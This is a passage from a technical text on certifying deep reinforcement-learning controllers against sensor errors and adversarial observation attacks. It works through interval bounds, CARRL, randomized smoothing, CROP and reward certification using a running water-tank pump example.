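Bounding the difference between two Q-values is better than bounding each one separately. On the tank, the separate ranges are 0.68 to 0.72 for "pump on" and 0.49 to 0.69 for "pump off". These overlap, even though the Q-value for "pump on" is always at least 0.01 higher. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* sets the stricter requirement that the separate ranges not overlap. Its method compresses the ranges during training until the best action's range is clear of the others. In simulation,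 the chosen actions then stayed the same throughout the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the check succeeds in four Atari games, averaging over 50 runs. They allowed an l-infinity error of 1/255, or one grey level, on every pixel. They trained the policy in this table with convex relaxation bounds.

| Game | Actions certified | Score on true frames | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
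| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

The certificates guarantee the score in Pong, but not in BankHeist, where 1.6% of the actions have no certificate. The RoadRunner policy's score did not drop under attack, although fewer than half of its actions had certificates. Its bounds may have been loose, the changed actions may not have affected the score, or a better attack might have lowered it.

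An ordinary Q-network had no certified actions in any of the four games, and under attack its Pong score fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible. A policy the group had trained against simulated attacks also had no certified actions, but it kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong. A certification rate of zero therefore doesn't distinguish a fragile policy from a robust one whose bounds are loose.

Each of these certificates applies to one observation. A plant can run the check at every decision, centred on the latest reading, and raise an alarm when the check fails. Alternatively, an engineer can divide the operating range into boxes before deployment and verify the network on each of them. The second approach shows in advance every zone that cannot be certified, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of sensors.

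### Choosing the action with the best floor

When a check fails, the controller must still choose an action. CARRL, the method of Everett and colleagues, computes a closed-form lower bound on each action's Q-value and takes the action with the highest bound.

Suppose the tank's level reading rises to 0.615 while the inflow stays at 0.50. The ordinary policy compares values of 0.73 for "pump on" and 0.79 for "pump off" and stops the pump. Given the sensor errors, the first value can lie between 0.71 and 0.75, and the second between 0.59 and 0.99. CARRL compares the lower bounds, 0.71 and 0.59, and keeps the pump running. Both hidden units are active here, so the bounds are exact. In general, the closed-form bound can be lower than the true minimum, and CARRL may then choose differently from a controller that uses the exact worst case.

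CARRL's cautious choice can be much worse than the best action for the true state, but CARRL certifies a limit on the loss. This limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. In the tank example, the limit is 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28, more than a quarter of the value of a perfect run, and the actual worst loss is 0.26.

Everett and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

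- On CartPole, the deliberate error of 0.075 that had cut the ordinary policy's score from 200 to 105 no longer did any harm when CARRL allowed for errors of 0.1. The score returned to 200, the maximum.
- In the collision-avoidance simulation, the vehicle chose among 11 headings and earned 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Larger values of ε reduced the number of collisions under both noise and attack. The reward improved up to an ε of about 0.1 and dropped sharply above about 0.2.
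- In Pong, an attacker shifted the image of the ball, and CARRL recovered most of the lost score when its ε was close to the size of the shift. Beyond that, its caution again cost points.

These scores are weaker evidence than the bounds. The attack in the first two tasks pushes the reading towards values that make the ordinary policy choose its worst action. It does not account for CARRL's own rule, so an attacker who knew that rule might find more damaging errors.

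The calculation is fast. On a single desktop processor, CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds per decision on CartPole, compared with 0.24 for the plain network, and 1.85 milliseconds in collision avoidance, compared with 0.30. A pump controller that decides every 10 seconds would have time for a much slower calculation. But when the team replaced the closed form with a slower linear program that gives tighter bounds, the two versions chose the same action in more than 99% of steps for ε below 0.1. At large ε, the closed form's bounds became loose. In one case its lower bound was 0.16, although the lowest Q-value the team found by sampling was 0.3.

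A controller can choose well with a rough bound, since only the ranking of the actions matters. Proving that the action stays the same requires the sign of the margin, so a change from 0.01 to −0.01 is enough to make the proof fail.

### Commands on a continuous scale

If the pump has a variable speed, almost any error in the readings changes the command a little, so the certificate gives a range of commands instead of requiring the same action. Suppose the tank network's final output sets the pump speed as a percentage of its maximum. The speed is 21% at the reading and can be anywhere from 1% to 23% within the error bounds, so sensor errors can slow the pump much more than they can speed it up.

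Whether that range is acceptable depends on the plant. If the pump moves 200 m³/h at full speed, the two extremes differ by about 0.12 m³ of water over 10 seconds. That difference may not matter once, but it could if the error persists for a whole run. Judging this requires interval bounds on the plant as well as the network.

CARRL has to compare a finite list of actions, so Everett and colleagues left continuous actions as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues bound how far observation noise can move a continuous command. On five simulated control tasks, training with a penalty on this movement made the certified limit several times smaller than for ordinary policies. Current verifiers can also check directly whether a network's output stays within a given range. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the tools check whether its output stays within a set distance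 of a simple linear formula. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 problems in this benchmark.

### The network's estimate and the plant's return

Kumar and colleagues raise the main objection to these methods, which is that they bound the network's Q-values. Q-values are estimates of the return, so a lower bound on them is not a lower bound on the plant's actual return.

This objection largely does not apply to the action check. The policy chooses an action by comparing its Q-values, so a positive margin proves that the pump stays on even if both estimates are far off.

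The objection holds for CARRL's floor. Everett and colleagues suggest subtracting α from every lower bound if the network's estimates are always within α of the true values. With α = 0.05, the floor for keeping the pump on at a level reading of 0.60 falls from 0.68 to 0.63. The subtraction is the same for all actions, so it never changes which one is chosen. But the engineer has to know α, and Everett and colleagues say that guaranteeing training converges to the true values is a major open problem.

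CARRL assumes the network has learned the return from taking an action now and acting optimally on true readings afterwards. In operation, the later readings can be wrong too, so even with perfect Q-values, a floor of 0.68 accounts for uncertainty in only the current reading.

In a 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues bounded the loss of return by how much a perturbation can change the policy's action probabilities. They measure this change as a number between 0 and 1 and take its largest value over all states. The worst loss in discounted return is at most that value times 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, the factor is 19,802, while the largest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point in every state. For a policy that always picks a single action,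 the change in each state is either 0 or 1, so one uncertifiable state, such as a level reading of 0.612 on the tank, makes the bound useless. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a certified reward was impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks. Kumar and colleagues obtained one a year later by adding random noise to the observations.

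## Certifying a single action by random smoothing

Random smoothing can also certify a single action. It runs the network on many noisy copies of one observation and uses only the recorded outputs, so the proof doesn't need to bound each layer. As with other smoothing certificates, the guarantee covers the policy with the noise included and holds with a stated confidence.

### Two overlapping clouds of noise

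*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the argument, which works for any classifier, even a fragile one. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each input and returns the answer that the original classifier gives most often across the noisy copies. In the tank example, suppose σ is 0.2 and the original classifier returns "pump on" for 60% of the noisy copies of a reading.

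A sensor error can now move the reading by up to 0.0112, the distance to the corner of the tank's error rectangle. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same distance, which is only 0.056 of its standard deviation, so the old and new clouds overlap by 97.8%. For any network, the share of "on" votes can therefore change by at most 2.2 percentage points, and "on" still wins with at least 57.8% of the votes.

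The exact formula follows from the worst possible network. For a shift of length d, this network has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift, and all its "on" answers lie on the side that the cloud is leaving. If "on" had a share p before the shift, it keeps

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.60) = 0.253. "On" keeps its majority if d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.051 here. With more than two answers, the runner-up can gain votes while the leader loses them, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the top two.

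Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the straight-boundary network has the same shares and changes its answer just beyond that distance. The proof holds for networks of any size or type. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that could handle classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### From votes to Q-values

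CROP-LoAct, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues use for single actions, averages Q-values instead of counting votes.

1. Before certification, run the policy and record the lowest and highest Q-values that occur, Vmin and Vmax.
2. At each decision, add m random noise vectors to the reading and evaluate the network on every noisy copy.
3. Clip any Q-value outside the range to the nearest limit, then average the Q-values for each action.
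4. Take the action with the highest average.
5. Rescale the top two averages to between 0 and 1, by subtracting Vmin and dividing by Vmax − Vmin. With the results q₁ and q₂, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

The tank's Q-values already run from 0 to 1. Suppose a larger network than the two-unit one in the previous section is trained on noisy readings, and its average Q-values with σ = 0.2 are 0.60 for "on" and 0.55 for "off". The radius is then 0.1 × (0.2533 − 0.1257) = 0.0128, just above the 0.0112 needed for the sensors.

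The formula holds because averaging over noise limits how fast a value can change as the reading moves, a property called Lipschitz continuity. In its simplest form, the limit is √(2/π)/σ, or about 4 per unit of distance on the tank. Since both averages can change at this rate, the gap of 0.05 between them can shrink by at most about 8 per unit, and they cannot become equal if the reading moves by less than about 0.0063.

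Comparing the actions by σΦ⁻¹(q) doubles this result. An error of size d in the reading changes σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d, because the worst case is again a straight boundary with values of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. On this scale, the two actions have values of 0.0507 and 0.0251. The error can lower the first by d and raise the second by d, so their order cannot change until d reaches half the gap, 0.0128.

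### What the samples cost

The exact averages are unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate them and allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. On the rescaled values, the allowance is Δ = √(ln(1/α)/2m), where α is the chance that a bound fails. The algorithm lowers q₁ by Δ, raises q₂ by Δ and then applies the formula. With α = 0.05, the tank gives:

| Noisy copies | Δ | q₁ lowered | q₂ raised | Certified radius |
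|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.561 | 0.589 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.0121 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.0128 |

Certifying the action here takes about 155,000 samples, so the 10,000 that Wu and colleagues use in their experiments are too few and a million are enough. Each of the two bounds can fail with probability 5%, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. Setting α to 0.025 for each bound restores 95% and raises the requirement to about 191,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues pick the leading answer from 100 samples and measure its share on 100,000 fresh ones, because if an answer leads a batch by luck, its share of that batch would overstate how common it is.

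Wu and colleagues needed between 2 and 9 seconds to evaluate their video-game networks 10,000 times on graphics processors. At that rate, 155,000 evaluations would take about 30 to 140 seconds, but the pump needs a command every 10 seconds. A tank network is far smaller and could probably keep up. With only two sensors, an engineer can also replace random sampling with numerical integration over the noise, which is much more accurate for the same number of evaluations but becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

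Choosing an action takes fewer samples than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a photograph and 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 noisy copies. But their classifier may abstain when the vote is close, which it did on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. CROP-LoAct never abstains and takes the action with the highest estimated average, even if that action has no certificate.

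The certificate applies to the exact averages, but the controller acts on estimates of them. An error of 0.0112 could bring the tank's averages as close as 0.578 and 0.572. If the difference between the two Q-values has a standard deviation of 0.3 across noisy copies, a controller that averages 100 copies would then choose the wrong command about 42% of the time, and one that averages 10,000 would do so about 2% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out the same weakness in their classifier, which an attacker can force to abstain while staying within the certified radius. They suggest certifying a smaller radius in which the leading answer keeps a fixed margin.

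### How much noise

Since the formula multiplies by σ, more noise might seem to certify more. But σ = 0.2 is a standard deviation of 2 m on a 10 m tank, forty times the gauge's largest error, and averaging over so much noise can change the policy. At the reading used in the previous section, the two-unit network preferred "on" by 0.70 to 0.49. Clipping its values to between 0 and 1 and averaging them exactly gives:

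| σ | Noise on the level | Average for "on" | Average for "off" | Command | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 m | 0.70 | 0.64 | on | 0.0017 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 m | 0.70 | 0.70 | on, barely | below 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 1 m | 0.69 | 0.72 | off | 0.0045 |
| 0.20 | 2 m | 0.64 | 0.73 | off | 0.025 |

No value of σ certifies "on" beyond a radius of 0.002, although the exact check proved that no permitted sensor error changes this network's command. At σ = 0.2, the certified radius is more than twice what the tank requires, but the certified command is the opposite of the original network's. The noise reaches readings where the network's output is strongly "off", and those outputs dominate the average. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the original network on inputs with the same noise added.

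The best σ depends on the task. Wu and colleagues scaled pixels to between 0 and 1 and found that a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost every policy in Pong. In Freeway, the robustly trained policies still played well at a σ of 4.0, but the certified radius for one of them peaked at a σ of 1.0 and then fell because the gap between the top two actions shrank.

The same rescaling that Everett and colleagues use for error bounds also allows the noise to differ between sensors. If the level and inflow noise have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, errors δ₁ and δ₂ shift the readings by √((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)²) standard deviations. With averages of 0.60 and 0.55, the proof holds for shifts up to 0.064. The largest shift, at the corner of the error rectangle, is 0.056 if both sensors have noise of 0.2, and 0.071 if the level noise is only 0.1. The proof would then fail unless the average for "off" dropped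 from 0.55 to 0.544, which is plausible because the policy would receive a less noisy level reading.

### The range of the Q-values

Wu and colleagues estimate Vmin and Vmax from the states that occur in sampled runs, but the network may produce values outside that range in other states. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) object in *Breaking the Barrier* that estimating too narrow a range inflates the certified radius. In their example, the top two averages are 3 and −3, σ is 0.1 and the algorithm draws 100 samples. The certified radius is 0.007 with a range of −10 to 10, but 0.086 with a range of −3.5 to 3.5.

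Wu and colleagues are right that clipping keeps the certificate valid for any range under the policy they define, because that policy averages clipped values, which cannot leave the range. The certificate can be invalid if one averages the raw Q-values and then uses an estimated range. For the two-unit network at σ = 0.2, the raw average for "off" is 2.27, far outside the range of 0 to 1. With clipping, a poor estimate of the range reduces performance, because it erases differences between values beyond the limits.

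An engineer can therefore choose a range that gives a larger radius. If clipping the larger network's Q-values to between 0.4 and 0.8 leaves the averages at 0.60 and 0.55, the rescaled values become 0.5 and 0.375, the radius rises to 0.032, and 1,000 samples are enough to certify a radius of 0.0121. The range must be the same for every reading. If the controller set it from the current reading, a sensor error could also move the limits, and the proof would fail.

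Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by going back to counting votes. Each noisy copy counts as 1 for its best action and 0 for the others, so the range is known. They call 10,000 samples impractical and use 100. For the tank to tolerate an error of 0.0112 with σ = 0.2, the winning command needs a proven vote share of at least 52.2%. Proving this at 95% confidence takes 65% of 100 votes or 53.5% of 10,000, so a small sample is enough when the policy clearly prefers one command.

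Voting and averaging can select different actions. If "on" is better by 0.1 in 70% of the noisy copies and worse by 0.3 in the other 30%, it wins the vote but has the lower average. For a plant where a rare wrong command is expensive, the average seems the better guide if the Q-values are accurate.

### Noisy readings that no tank can produce

When the water level is 9 m and σ = 0.2, 31% of the noisy copies exceed the tank's 10 m maximum. A programmer might clip these readings to 10 m or discard them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows when such repairs keep the certificate valid.

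Clipping is safe because it acts as an extra first layer of the network. Discarding is also safe if the permitted readings form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. The tank's rectangle of possible readings is convex.

Other filters can invalidate the proof. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest agree, the winning votes come from only 9% of all copies, and the proof depends on that 9%. In an example with one input and σ = 1, Khilji and colleagues keep only the copies on which the network is more than 90% confident. At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of these vote for one answer, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error and here gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

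### Several controllers at once

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to teams in which each agent has its own policy and observations. They count votes and compute a radius separately for each agent, and the smallest radius applies to the whole team. If three connected tanks have radii of 0.020, 0.013 and 0.009, the joint certificate covers only 0.009, which is less than the sensors require.

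The training method can affect how much the radii differ between agents. In a two-agent game, one method produced a much larger radius for the second agent than for the first, while another produced similar radii for both. Mu and colleagues suggest that the first method lets one agent settle for a simpler strategy once its partner has learned a useful one.

Every certificate also has some chance of being wrong. Three tanks making 60 decisions each require 180 tests, and if each test has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that all 180 are right is about 1 in 10,000. Dividing α by the number of tests controls the overall chance of error but can reject many sound certificates. Mu and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued. They first multiply each agent's p-value by the agent's importance, measured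 by how much the team's Q-value depends on its action.

That weighting weakens the guarantee. An importance of 0.1 turns a failing p-value of 0.2 into a passing 0.02. The result also depends on the units of the reward, since doubling every reward doubles the importance. The calculation excludes agents that fail the test, so the joint radius covers only those that remain. For a plant, dividing α by 180 seems preferable. Hoeffding's allowance grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so the stricter test needs only 2.7 times as many samples for the same Δ.

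### Smoothing a pump speed

For a variable-speed pump, Sun and colleagues take the median command over the noisy copies. An error of size ε can move this median no further than the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the commands at the original reading. Unlike a bound on the mean, these percentiles don't require a known range for the commands, and a few extreme outputs hardly affect them.

For the tank, ε is 0.0112 and σ is 0.2. Suppose the speeds over the noisy copies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

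| Noisy copies | Percentiles that enclose the command | Pump speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.7 to 64.3 | 36.3% to 43.7% |
| 10,000 | 46.5 to 53.5 | 39.1% to 40.9% |
| Unlimited | 47.8 to 52.2 | 39.4% to 40.6% |

With 100 copies, most of the width comes from sampling error. If the controller sets several motors, the method bounds each command separately.

### Acting on one noisy reading

The policies above evaluate many noisy copies of the observation before every decision. Wu and colleagues also study a policy that adds noise once and acts on the result. It needs only one evaluation per decision, but its actions are random.

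Suppose "on" is the better command for 70% of the noisy copies of a steady reading. A policy that takes a vote over enough copies keeps the pump running, but one that draws a single copy stops it in 30% of its decisions. Over 60 decisions in ten minutes, the single-copy policy switches the pump about 25 times, which would soon wear out most pump motors. This policy cannot have an action certificate in the usual sense, because the same reading can lead to either command. The Gaussian argument still bounds the probability of each command, and under an error of 0.0112 the pump runs with a probability of at least 68%. Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward of policies that act on a single noisy copy.

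## Certifying the total reward of a run

In policy smoothing, a method named by Kumar and colleagues, the policy adds noise once per decision. It therefore has no fixed action to certify, but an engineer can measure the distribution of its returns over many runs. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can lower that distribution. Their theorem holds for any network and any plant, including policies with memory and plants with random disturbances, because the proof uses only the distribution of the added noise.

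### Why the proof for one reading fails

An hour on the tank has 360 decisions with two readings each, so the policy receives 720 numbers, all with Gaussian noise. If an attack only moved the centre of their joint distribution, the whole run could be treated as one large input, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues would apply with the run budget B in place of the error in a single reading.

An adaptive attacker can do more, because it can infer something about the noise from the policy's actions. Suppose the pump starts whenever the noisy level is high. An attacker who sees it start knows that the first noise draw was probably positive and can lower the second reading, or raise it if the pump stays off. One part of the cloud then moves down and the other moves up, so the attacked runs no longer form a Gaussian cloud and the overlap calculation does not apply. Kumar and colleagues give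 a two-step example in which the true readings never change. On a real tank, the noise also alters later water levels by changing what the pump does.

### Reducing every attack to one shift

Any outcome that can be checked from a complete record of the run, such as "the return is at least 350", has some probability p without an attack, when the readings contain only the smoothing noise. The goal is to find how low an attacker with budget B can push that outcome's probability.

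The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Among all outcomes that have probability p without the attack, the one whose probability drops most under the attack consists of the records whose likelihood falls by the largest proportion. For an adaptive attacker, this set of records can be very complicated, so Kumar and colleagues first simplify the attacker.

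1. **Remove the attacker's randomness.** An attacker who tosses coins does no better than one who always follows the most damaging result of the toss. It is therefore enough to consider fixed rules that turn the record so far into a perturbation.
2. **Merge the perturbations, working backwards.** Suppose two decisions remain and 0.05 of the budget is left. If the attacker spends 0.03 now, √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04 remains for the last decision. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the size of the last perturbation matters in the worst case, and the choice of 0.03 already fixes that size, whatever noise the policy draws. The two perturbations together are a fixed shift of length 0.05. A single perturbation of 0.05 at the earlier decision does the same worst-case damage. Repeating this step leaves one perturbation of size B, in one coordinate of the first reading.
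3. **Solve the problem in one dimension.** The noise in that coordinate has standard deviation σ. Its centre is 0 without the attack and B with it. The worst outcome with probability p is that the value stays below σΦ⁻¹(p), and after the shift its probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the formula for a single reading, with B replacing the size of one error. In the worst case, an attacker who watches every command has no advantage over one who uses the whole budget on the first reading.

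The first reading is not necessarily the best target on a particular tank, because the bound describes the worst combination of plant, policy and attack. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that reaches this bound. It pays out only if the first noisy reading is below a threshold. An equivalent plant would be a tank whose first level reading determines whether a safety valve works for the next hour. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the threshold lies 0.465 above the true reading, and an attacker who raises the reading by B reduces that gap by B.

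The formula is therefore tight, but a wrong command does much less harm in an ordinary tank than in this one, because it lasts ten seconds and the next command can correct it. The gap between the two tanks tends to widen as runs get longer.

### One hour on the tank

To cover both sensors at their error limits for an hour, the budget has to be 0.0112 × √360 = 0.212. Suppose σ is 0.2 and, without an attack, the smoothed policy achieves a return of at least 350 out of 360 in 99% of runs. Then

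Φ(2.326 − 0.212/0.2) = Φ(1.266) = 0.897

Under every attack within the budget, the return is at least 350 in about 90% of runs. An attack can raise the share of runs with a return below 350 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

The 99% assumption is demanding because, at σ = 0.2, the policy has to achieve it with noise of 2 m on every level reading. Reducing the noise makes good performance easier to achieve but much harder to certify. The table shows what is needed to guarantee 90% with the same budget.

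| σ | Noise on the level | Share of unattacked runs that must succeed | Runs without a failure needed to prove it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 m | 99.04% | about 310 |
| 0.10 | 1 m | 99.97% | about 9,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 m | 99.999998% | about 180 million |

At σ = 0.05, the guarantee cannot be obtained in practice, however good the policy is. To certify a full hour, an engineer has to train a policy that performs well under noise far larger than the sensor error.

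A policy that remembers past readings can average away some of the noise. The program must then draw the noise once for each reading and store the noisy value, as Kumar and colleagues do. If a policy that reads the last five observations drew fresh noise each time it reused one, the same sensor error would enter five separate noisy values, so the budget in the formula would have to grow by a factor of √5.

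### A floor under the mean return

The theorem bounds the probability of one outcome at a time. To bound the mean return, Kumar and colleagues apply it to the probability that the return exceeds x, for every threshold x. If the return is never negative, its mean equals the area under the curve of these probabilities plotted against x. Replacing each probability with its lower bound from the theorem and computing the new area gives a lower bound on the mean return.

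Suppose only four returns are possible on the tank. Without an attack, the smoothed policy scores 360 in 90% of runs, 350 in 9%, 300 in 0.9% and 0 in 0.1%. The bottom row of the table is 300 times the first share, plus 50 times the second, plus 10 times the third, where each multiplier is the step from one return to the next.

| Return | Without attack | Floor, exact shares known | Floor, 10,000 runs, DKW | Floor, 10,000 runs, Clopper–Pearson |
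|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 96.6% |
| At least 350 | 99.0% | 89.7% | 82.2% | 88.2% |
| 360 | 90.0% | 58.7% | 55.8% | 57.3% |
| Mean | 358 | 344 | 307 | 340 |

The last two columns allow for sampling error at 95% confidence. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality subtracts the same margin from the whole curve, here 1.4 percentage points. Although small next to 90%, this margin is large next to a failure rate of 0.1%, and the formula magnifies it, which lowers the certified mean by 37 points.

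The Clopper–Pearson method computes an exact interval for one share at a time, and the interval is narrow when failures are rare. Three shares need three intervals, so each interval may miss the true share with a probability of only 0.05/3. The engineer must also fix the thresholds before looking at the runs. On CartPole, Kumar and colleagues computed a separate interval for each of the 200 time steps, at 99.975% confidence, and found the certificates slightly better than with DKW. On the tank, the difference is much larger because failures are so rare.

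Bounding each step separately has another advantage when the error in each sensor reading is limited. The level after decision t depends only on the first t readings, whose errors have an l2 size of at most 0.0112 × √t, so early steps need a smaller budget. If the level is in the band with probability 0.99 after each decision, the guaranteed mean return rises from 323 with the full budget of 0.212 at every step to 339 with the budget that applies at each step.

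Nearly all the time is spent before deployment. Kumar and colleagues needed 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per run on CartPole and about 1.4 seconds on Freeway, so 10,000 runs on one graphics card take roughly half an hour for CartPole and four hours for Freeway. For the tank, 10,000 one-hour runs on the real plant would take 417 days. The runs therefore have to come from a simulator, and the certified floor applies to the simulated tank rather than the real one.

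### Mean and percentile bounds in CROP

Wu and colleagues certify the same kind of policy but limit the error to ε at each step, which corresponds to a run budget of ε√H. Their bound on the mean uses the fact that noise limits how fast an average can change:

floor = mean without attack − (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ

For the tank, the last term is 360 × 0.798 × 1.06 = 305, which leaves a floor of 54, compared with 344 from the shifted distribution. Wu and colleagues consider this bound too loose for practical use. An easy improvement is to measure returns from the middle of their range, which halves the constant and raises the floor to 206. The bound is still loose because the formula uses only the mean and the range. It doesn't account for whether a policy almost always scores close to 360 or alternates between very good and very bad runs.

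Their percentile bound uses the whole distribution. To find a floor under the p-th percentile of the attacked returns, one reads off a lower percentile p′ of the unattacked returns, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For the median, p = 50% gives p′ = 14.4%. In the tank example, the return at that percentile is 360, so the median return under attack is still perfect. For the 10th percentile, p′ is 0.96% and the floor is 300, and for the 1st, p′ is 0.04% and the floor is 0. An operator should ask for the low percentiles, because a median of 360 is compatible with almost half of all runs going badly.

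To allow for sampling error, the algorithm sorts the sampled returns and takes one slightly below the estimated percentile. If p′ is too small, even the lowest sampled return may be too high to use as a lower bound. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, p′ must be at least 0.03%, so the method gives no lower bound on the median once ε√H exceeds 3.4σ, which is 0.69 on the tank.

The proof of these global bounds assumes that the attacker fixes all the perturbations before the run. This holds for a constant calibration offset but not for an attacker who reacts to the pump, and Wu and colleagues state that the bounds cannot be applied in that case. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does cover adaptive attackers, and setting B = ε√H in it gives exactly the same percentile formula. The bound on the mean also follows from this theorem. An engineer can therefore keep CROP's numbers and use the theorem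 to justify them against adaptive attackers.

### Following every action an attacker could cause

CROP also includes a search algorithm, CROP-LoRE, which computes a lower bound on the return itself rather than on its mean or a percentile. It applies to policies that average Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation.

The search needs to know which actions an error of size ε could cause. If q₁ is the highest average Q-value, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and q₂, q₃ and so on are the next highest, then an error smaller than

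r_k = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1}))

can lead only to one of the k best actions. For k = 1, this is the usual certified radius. Starting from a given state with ε = 0, Wu and colleagues simulate the single run that the policy produces and store the radius at which each alternative action becomes possible. They then raise ε to the smallest stored radius, simulate the new branch to its end, store the radii along it, and repeat. At every stage, the lowest return among all branches is the floor.

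As an example, suppose the policy makes three decisions on the tank. The correct command is "on" each time, the certified radii are 0.020, 0.008 and 0.015, and the level stays in the band throughout.

| Error size reaches | What becomes possible | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the original run | 3 |
| 0.008 | The pump stops at the second decision | 2 |
| 0.010 | After that, it also stays off at the third | 1 |
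| 0.015 | In the original run, it stops at the third decision | 1 |

The sensors' value of 0.0112 lies between the second and third nonzero sizes, so the floor is 1. The radius of 0.010 belongs to a state that the original run never visits, so checking only the radii along that run would have missed it.

The tree contains every action that a permitted error could cause, so the bound holds however the attacker chooses the errors, and covering adaptive attackers requires no further theorem. The search also uses the plant's real response to a wrong command, so a harmless mistake does not lower the bound. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the certified lower bound often equalled the return under an actual attack, so in those cases it could not have been higher.

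The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and a deterministic plant, in which each action leads to exactly one next state. The tank is not deterministic, because its inflow varies. An engineer could make it so by replaying one recorded hour of inflow, but the floor would hold only for that hour and that starting level. Wu and colleagues similarly fix the random seed of their video games and certify one starting state at a time.

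Fully deterministic tasks are open to a more basic objection. Kumar and colleagues point out that a controller could solve a deterministic game by memorizing a winning sequence of actions and ignoring all observations, which would make it immune to observation errors. They therefore add randomness to their Atari games. A plant that needs sensors has unpredictable disturbances, which the search leaves out.

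The search can also take exponential time. It stops following a branch once the branch's reward reaches the lowest return found so far. This works only if rewards are never negative, so Wu and colleagues changed the scoring of one game. They searched 200 steps in the Atari games but only 10 in CartPole and a highway driving simulation, where almost every step earns a reward.

Each state also needs its own certified radii, estimated from 10,000 noisy copies. Wu and colleagues give the confidence in the whole tree as (1 − α)^N, where 1 − α is the probability that each estimate is right and N is the number of states at which the attacker can act. They expect N to be small because real attackers can usually disturb only a few steps. This assumption fits neither their own threat model, in which the attacker perturbs every observation, nor sensor noise. With α = 0.05, the confidence is below 50%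 by 14 states. Dividing α by the number of tests restores the confidence to at least 1 − α, provided that the engineer limits the number of states in advance.

### Replacing the integral with an optimization

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, presents ReCePS, which again applies to policies that add noise once per decision. It describes an attack by how much the attack changes the probability distribution over whole runs. Let P be the distribution without an attack and Q the distribution with one. An f-divergence is the average, under P, of f(Q/P), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero if the attack changes nothing. ReCePS converts the perturbation budget into a limit D on the divergence, then searches for the lowest mean return among all distributions Q within that limit.

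There are infinitely many such distributions, but a standard result on convex duality reduces the search to two numbers, ν > 0 and η. The floor is the largest value of

ν[η − E f\*(η + D − J/ν)], where f\*(x) is the maximum of xy − f(y) over y > 0

J is the return of an unattacked run, and E is the average over such runs. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid floor, so a poor choice only weakens the certificate. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 runs to choose ν and η. They then evaluate the expression on 10,000 new runs and subtract an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence.

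For l2 budgets, the certificate uses the hockey-stick divergence. With a parameter λ of at least 1, this divergence is the largest amount by which an attack can raise the probability of any outcome above λ times its normal value. In the one-hour example, a bad run normally has a probability of 1%, so under attack its probability is at most λ × 1% plus the divergence. The divergence is determined by two overlapping Gaussian distributions.

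| λ | Divergence for B/σ = 1.06 | Highest probability of a bad run | Guaranteed share of good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.404 | 0.414 | 59% |
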